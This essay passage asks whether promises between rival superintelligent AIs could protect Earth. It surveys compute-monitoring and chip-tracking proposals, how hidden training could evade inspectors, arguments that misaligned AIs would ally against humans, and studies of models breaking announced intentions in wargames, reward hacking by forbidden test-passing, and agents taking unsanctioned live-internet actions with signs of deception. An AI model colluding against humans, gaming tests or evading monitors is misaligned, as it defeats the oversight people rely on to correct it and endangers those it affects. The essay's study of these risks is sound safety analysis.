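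When Glass simulated strong competition, about 20 per cent of 2,000 random starting populations ended with Chivalry and the defenceless both surviving. In the rest, the defenceless practically disappeared. Chivalry generally needed a head start over the rival strategy. Under his scoring, a player lost about five times as much when one protector stopped sharing with it as it gained by exploiting one defenceless player, so exploitation brought a net gain only if there were more than about five defenceless players for each protector. Humans might be worse off than the defenceless in this game, because the defenceless had all the power in half their encounters.

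The last possibility is an enforcer that its makers cannot amend, like Consensus-1 in the AI Futures Project's scenarios. If its terms protected humans, the two AIs could no longer agree to split Earth, even if both wanted to. The enforcer could also give humans an effective veto by accepting changes to those terms only with their consent. That would be better than permanent terms, because people may discover that the original wording left out something they need, such as a limit on waste heat from solar collectors.

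But the AIs would first have to accept these terms, and each would give up a possible gain of 0.5 by doing so. They might consider this a small sacrifice for a settlement that divided the rest of the solar system without a war, but they would have no reason to make it unless somebody whose cooperation they needed insisted. That demand would have to come before an enforcer with other terms was running.

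### Would rival AIs combine against humans?

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs whose goals differ from each other's as much as from humanity's would more likely ally against humans than report one another's plots. That would undermine the hope some people have of staying safe by making AIs watch one another. One of the paper's reasons is that the AIs could promise one another a share in a successor they built together. Humans who did not know how to specify their own values in code could not join such a deal, or check an AI's claim that it had included them.

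Its main, simpler argument is that powerful parties can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with weak ones. In the essay's example, a tribe tries to exploit the hatred between two colonising nations by offering to help one trap the other. The offer is good, and the first nation seriously considers it. But before its next meeting with the tribe, it meets its rival many times about other matters and uses the offer to gain small advantages. The rival works out what is happening and makes a better offer. Nobody planned to betray the tribe, but it was absent from most of the bargaining. Kokotajlo's colonial comparison also supports this argument.

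Some evidence suggests that AIs could find it easier to trust each other than to trust humans. Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play the prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar they were to the other player. Six never cooperated at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. The other three were less predictable, and one of them, GPT 5.4 mini, defected at every level. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so an AI might win another's trust by faking a resemblance.

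A commenter on the *Common-Sense Case* replies that misaligned AIs are natural enemies of each other too. AIs that cared somewhat about humans could form a coalition around that shared concern, and the misaligned AIs would then have to form their own. The commenter compares the second group to Germany and Japan in the Second World War, which would probably have fought each other if they had won. Members of such an alliance have reason to hold back forces for the next war, or to change sides early for a good enough offer.

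Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, likewise doubts that AIs would reliably reach agreements. He warns that bargaining between them could fail catastrophically even if each was aligned, and that developers cannot safely leave this problem to the AIs.

This reply seems right about how fragile such alliances would be, but it is less reassuring than it appears because distrust between AIs would also undermine their promise to leave Earth alone, which has to last much longer. Suppose any agreement between them has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year. An alliance that needs one year to disempower humanity would then have a 98 per cent chance of lasting long enough, while a promise to spare Earth would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century.

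If AIs could bind themselves better, both kinds of agreement would last longer, so humans would benefit only if the terms protected them. The AIs most likely to ask for such terms may have trouble joining the negotiation. Dai points out that an AI that humans can shut down or alter probably couldn't merge with one they can't, because the other AI would have to accept human control over the successor. Rivals might prefer to deal with AIs that didn't have to accept human control.

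## What could be checked, and how present AI systems behave

Nobody can punish a breach without noticing it first. To check an AI's promise to leave Earth alone, an inspector would want to know where the AI's hardware is, what the hardware is doing and what the AI intends. Inspectors in Antarctica could mostly rely on looking at stations and ships, since a state could hardly take territory there without them. An AI needs hardware too, but it could use the same data centre to answer customers' questions and to plan a seizure of farmland.

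The most detailed proposals for such checks describe how governments could monitor each other's AI programmes. Rival AIs could use similar methods on each other, and humans could use them on AIs as long as they kept access to the hardware.

### Where the hardware is

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's slowdown scenario, the United States and China begin by counting chips. *Introducing Plan A* explains that only a few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so the two governments could order the factories to sell only to licensed customers and send auditors to check that they comply. Finding the chips already in use would be slightly harder. Most are in data centres that use a power station's worth of electricity, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The project expects to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way. These chips would then go to licensed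 sites that both countries could inspect.

As a worst case, the plan assumes that China has hidden all of the other 1.5 per cent of the chips and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The project calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. If research speed is roughly proportional to computing power, ten years on 1.5 per cent of the chips equals about 55 days on all of them. The estimate therefore relies on the world having stopped at least about two months short of the danger point. The plan would also make companies publish their research, which a hidden programme could use. For this reason, the plan is designed to hold back better algorithms and get most of its progress from extra chips, which a hidden programme could not copy.

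Export controls are the closest thing to chip tracking today, and smugglers get around them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press reports point to nearly 300,000, so investigators may have found fewer than half. Plan A should track chips better because China would let inspectors in and help with the count, though it would still have a motive to leave some chips out.

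Tracking would also stop working eventually. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that chips and algorithms will improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, and says the agreement should achieve its purpose before then, within a few decades at most. Consumer devices could also be used for secret training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's estimate that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could do that secretly now, but it might become possible if an AI boom multiplied the production of such devices. The plan would therefore cap sales or redesign the chips once production was heading for about twice its present level.

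A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raises the more sudden possibility that American and Chinese officials could both learn an extremely efficient recipe for superintelligence. Each government could then run many copies in secret, and counting data centres would not reveal them.

A few decades of informative chip counts may be enough for a plan whose main purpose is to get to 2040 safely, but a promise about Earth would have to hold for much longer.

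### What the hardware is doing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a stricter proposal from MIRI researchers, would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. It would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and let anyone do smaller ones. Nobody could keep chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared chips by tracking sales and electricity use, and countries could demand inspections of suspicious sites.

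The thresholds and the chip limit fit together fairly well. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use half of that. At that rate, sixteen of them would reach 10²² operations in two weeks and 10²⁴ in four years. A small group with legal hardware could easily evade the monitoring rule, but it would need years to break the ban.

Better algorithms would weaken both limits, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. Inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips, so they would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers. Plan A would require companies to publish their research. This would make cheating by a known company easier to spot, but it would also help any undetected programme.

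Inside a monitored site, inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly send each other updates, whereas answering a question produces little traffic. If each rack of chips were limited to sending 10 megabytes a second, one update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours, and ordinary training needs many thousands of updates. Researchers are working on ways to compress the updates or send them less often, so a limit that works today might be too loose later.

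Inspectors could also record the traffic and repeat a random sample of the jobs to see whether they get the same output. If they repeat a fraction s of all jobs, and n of the jobs are illicit, the chance that they miss every one is

(1 − s)ⁿ.

If inspectors repeat one job in a thousand, chosen at random, somebody who slips in 3,000 illicit jobs has a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection. Checking a small sample is therefore likely to expose cheating that takes a lot of computation, but would probably miss cheating that takes very little.

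In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology will take one or two years to get ready. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is less confident. He notes that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. He also disputes supporters' description of the system as "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the monitoring devices, the people who judged the evidence and the other side's first declaration of what it owned.

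Even perfect monitoring of this kind would mainly catch people training forbidden AIs. It would do much less to catch an existing AI that was planning to break its promise, because the AI could plan during ordinary use. For example, it could run on a licensed chip at a licensed site while working out how to buy up a country's farmland. Proving exactly which program was running would not help much either, unless somebody could predict from the program what it would decide.

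### Answering a breach and leaving the agreement

Plan A, a deal between the United States and China, would leave both countries with far more chips than before. If the deal failed, they could turn these chips to AI research and race faster than if they had never made the deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes the plan's remedy, which its designers call mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages. A country that caught the other cheating could stop the messages or destroy the other's data centres.

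Friedman objects that hostages like these may not keep the peace, because a government that feared losing its data centres in a false alarm might seize or attack the other side's first. The messages would still suit a human veto fairly well. If the AIs' chips stopped working without regular approval from a human institution, humans could enforce a refusal without an army. The AIs would have to accept such chips while they still depended on human factories, and the veto would end once they could make their own chips.

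According to Friedman, the project's own analysis puts the agreement's chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. If the risk stayed constant, that would be about 6.3 per cent a year, and the agreement would have roughly one chance in 700 of surviving a century intact. The plan is to have trustworthy AIs by then, so the agreement does not need to last that long, but a promise about Earth has no such end date.

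In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) discusses how a country should be allowed to leave such an agreement. Finke assumes a limit on training like the one Scher and colleagues propose, but no means for one country to shut down another's chips. A country's main reason to comply would then be that cheating would damage its reputation. Reputation matters most to a country that expects to go on trading with those it might cheat, and Finke is unsure that countries with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with countries without it. Humans would likewise worry that AIs might gain too little from trading with them to care about a reputation for keeping agreements.

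None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed includes criteria for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. Finke compares possible criteria partly by how accurately they capture the real danger and partly by how easily everyone can agree that they have been met. These two aims generally conflict. Nobody can dispute whether a fixed date has passed, but it may pass before AI is safe. A panel of experts could judge safety directly, but governments might reject its verdict. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for relaxing the limit.

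A promise to spare Earth involves the same choice between broad terms and terms that are easy to check. "Keep Earth fit for humans" covers nearly everything people need, but the parties could argue endlessly about what it requires. An AI's compliance with "No collector inside this ring" is easy to check, but the AI could comply and still overheat the planet. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the letter of any condition that stands between them and a profit. AIs would presumably be better at this.

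Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, to give the others time to keep up with a newcomer. The fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long. Four months' notice might be almost useless to Earth, because notice only helps people who can act on it, and an AI whose industry doubled every month would be sixteen times as large by the end of that period.

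The draft by Scher and colleagues has another weakness for anyone outside the leading powers. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and its designers want few parties to have to approve changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Other countries would live under rules that the council could change without their approval. If the leading AIs set up a similar council for Earth, humans would be in the same position as those countries.

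### Four light-years away

Chip counting works because nearly all chips come from a few known factories on one planet, but AIs in space would make their own. A large industry would still be hard to conceal because it would give off its waste heat as infrared light. That light would show roughly where the machines are and how much energy they use, but not what they are making.

News travels quickly within the solar system, since light takes about eight minutes to reach Earth from the Sun and around four hours from Neptune. The nearest star is a little over four light-years away. If an AI with a settlement four light-years away started building a fleet there to take Earth, or building another AI that had made no promise about Earth, nobody here could know for four years. A response sent at once, at close to the speed of light, would take another four years to arrive. If the settlement's industry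 doubled every year, it would by then be 256 times as large as in the images that prompted the response.

An attack on Earth would bring its own news with it, but not by much. If the settlement is a distance D away and its ships travel at speed v, the light from their launch arrives ahead of them by

D/v − D/c,

where c is the speed of light. At half the speed of light, Earth gets four years' warning. At 90 per cent it gets about five months, and at 99 per cent, the speed Forethought considers for small probes, about 15 days. (Probes that had to slow down before landing would take longer and give more warning.) A guard stationed near Earth could still meet the attack, but it would have to be ready all the time, against every settlement within reach.

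Delay also makes threats less credible. An AI that loses interest in Earth's people over eight years, or becomes weaker than the offender, will not carry out a punishment it once intended. An apparent breach may also have ended years before anyone sees it. The observer must then either respond to something that may no longer exist or wait years for a reply.

Forethought's nightwatchman, an enforcer that travels with every probe, would avoid most of the delay because it would already be there. But humans could hardly supervise it. If they found a mistake in its instructions, the correction would take four years to arrive, and they would wait another four to learn whether it had worked. If nobody could change the terms without human consent, the enforcer would have to wait eight years for an answer and hold the settlement to the old terms in the meantime.

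### What an AI intends

Today's AI companies try to judge their models' intentions from tests, monitoring and the reasoning the models write before they act. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. It had rated the risk very low in its previous report, in February. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

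A finding of low risk means little unless the methods behind it would have detected a high risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company's methods produce a finding of low risk 90 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 80 per cent of the time when it is high. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing that finding, put the chance that the risk is low at only 53 per cent. The risk may also be low only because a model is too weak to do much harm, which would not be a reason to trust a superintelligence.

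*Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in its own report, including a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions, and training that exposed the models' written reasoning to grading. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that graders like, and inspectors then lose one of their few ways to see what it is trying to do. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, but rival AIs would have less reason to publish theirs.

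Testing works best if the model cannot tell that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly 2026) describes a method for staging realistic situations, with variations such as a threat to replace the model and different degrees of autonomy. None of the models tested could reliably distinguish the resulting records from those of real use. A model that cannot tell the difference cannot reliably save its misbehaviour for real use, so its good behaviour in the test is more informative. But a real chance to take over a planet is much harder to simulate than ordinary work at an AI company, particularly if the AI is more intelligent than the people building the simulation.

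### What models announce and what they do

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models in charge of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. On every turn, each model announced what it intended to do and then chose its action, so its opponent could compare the two and judge its credibility. The models did what they had announced about 70 per cent of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 did so 72 to 75 per cent of the time, and Gemini 50 per cent. Payne attributes Gemini's lower rate to a strategy of being unpredictable.

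Claude departed from its average once a crisis had reached the nuclear level, when 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had said they would be. An opponent that relied on Claude's overall record would have been wrong more often than not about the most dangerous moves. Humans who judged an AI by how well it had kept small promises could make the same mistake about a promise to give up Earth, because Earth would be a far bigger temptation than anything in the record.

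These were games, and a model may bluff when it knows it is playing one. The announcements were also not promises in the usual sense, because nothing required the models to follow them. The experiment is better evidence that models can use a reputation for honesty strategically than of how often they would break a treaty. In one crisis, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, and the simulation's rule for accidents turned it into an all-out nuclear war. Rivals that judged each other only by results could mistake such an accident for a decision.

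Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) examines whether cheating arises and spreads among AI agents working in teams. In the basic version, an agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty. The agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed this test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

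When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file listing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33 per cent) cheated, even though the file was still empty and gave them nobody to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44 per cent) cheated.

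Cheating on a faulty test does little harm, and these agents were not rivals with goals of their own, so the percentages are little guide to how often AIs would break a treaty. More worryingly, the share of single agents that cheated rose from 7 to 44 per cent when they were told in one sentence which code would get through, even though that sentence did not permit cheating. This suggests checking agreements for wording from which AIs could learn what they can get away with.

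The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence closer to real harm. In July 2026 it was testing AI agents' hacking ability with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026). Some of these actions were directed at real people and organisations, though AISI knows of no resulting harm. It warned that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and that it could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

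AISI saw only a small number of events in this incident, under very specific conditions, and could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. But it did report signs of possible deception, and the conduct was more severe than it had anticipated.

The agents may have thought everything was part of the exercise, but the people and organisations they targeted had something to lose and no part in the task. Humans would be in much the same position in an agreement between AIs. An AI that mistook a real situation for a test could break a promise about Earth without realising it. Humans might find it hard to correct the mistake, since a test could easily include somebody who claims the situation is real.

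### What a clean record would be worth

Far more capable systems could behave better or worse than the ones in these tests. Some of today's bad conduct may be carelessness, such as failing to notice that a target is real, and a more intelligent AI might stop making such mistakes. It might also have well-developed goals of its own, which would make its breaches rarer and much better timed. An AI that meant to keep its promise permanently and one that meant to keep it only until breaking it was safe would both pass every test before that point, so more passes would not help to distinguish them.

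Even for an AI that breaks promises at random, a clean record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If it passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, is about

3 / n.

If an AI passes all of 1,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent per temptation, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an AI that faced one real temptation a week would more likely than not break its promise within five years. Showing that it would probably keep its promise for a century would take more than 20,000 tests without a failure, all of them as tempting as the real thing. Nobody could safely test the most tempting situation, in which the AI could take Earth and nobody could stop it.
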